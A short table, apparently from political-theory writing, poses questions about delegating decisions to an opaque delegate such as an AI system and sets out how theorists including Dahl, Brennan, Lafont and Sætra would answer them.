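| Has it had to choose between aims, and did it refer those choices back? | Christiano and Dahl would want the choices back with citizens or their representatives; Brennan could accept them from a competent and morally reasonable delegate |
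| Can outsiders check its reasons without relying on the delegate itself? | Lafont would see blind deference if they cannot; Sætra could accept an opaque system with a good record and a backup |
| Does a named person answer for failures, with enough power to prevent them? | Sætra could accept responsibility for the system as a whole; Ford would want people to make every policy decision themselves |
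| Can people challenge both a single decision and the rule behind it? | Lafont would give most weight to challenging the rule; Brennan's jury argument gives most weight to the person whose own case went wrong |
| Could the principal take the power back within a year and use it? | For Dahl, a "no" turns a delegate into a guardian; Brennan would also ask whether the principal would decide competently |
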